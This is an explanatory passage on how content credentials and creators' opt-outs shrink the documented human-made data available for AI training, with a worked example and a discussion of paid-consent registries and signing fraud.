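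The people most likely to sign their work may also be the most likely to withhold it from AI training. Many creators adopt credentials to protect their rights, and the World Privacy Forum describes a design program that lets them attach both a verified name and an AI preference. Suppose that 2 million photographs in a collection of 100 million have camera credentials, and 70% of those forbid generative training. If a builder respects the refusals and keeps nearly all the other photographs, only 600,000 with credentials remain, and the share of the collection with good evidence of human origin falls from 2% to about 0.6%.

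When creators refuse to let their work be used for training, builders have less documented work to train on, but that does not justify ignoring the refusals. If builders ignored them, creators would have less reason to attach credentials, and the supply of documented work would shrink further.

Payment could bring some of it back. The World Privacy Forum describes a prototype registry that records whether creators consent to training and sends royalty-like payments to those who do, using wallet details from their credentials. At one cent each, 100 million photographs would cost $1 million. But payment would also attract people who generate pictures in bulk and sign them as their own photographs, so the builder would have to check paid material at least as carefully as free material.
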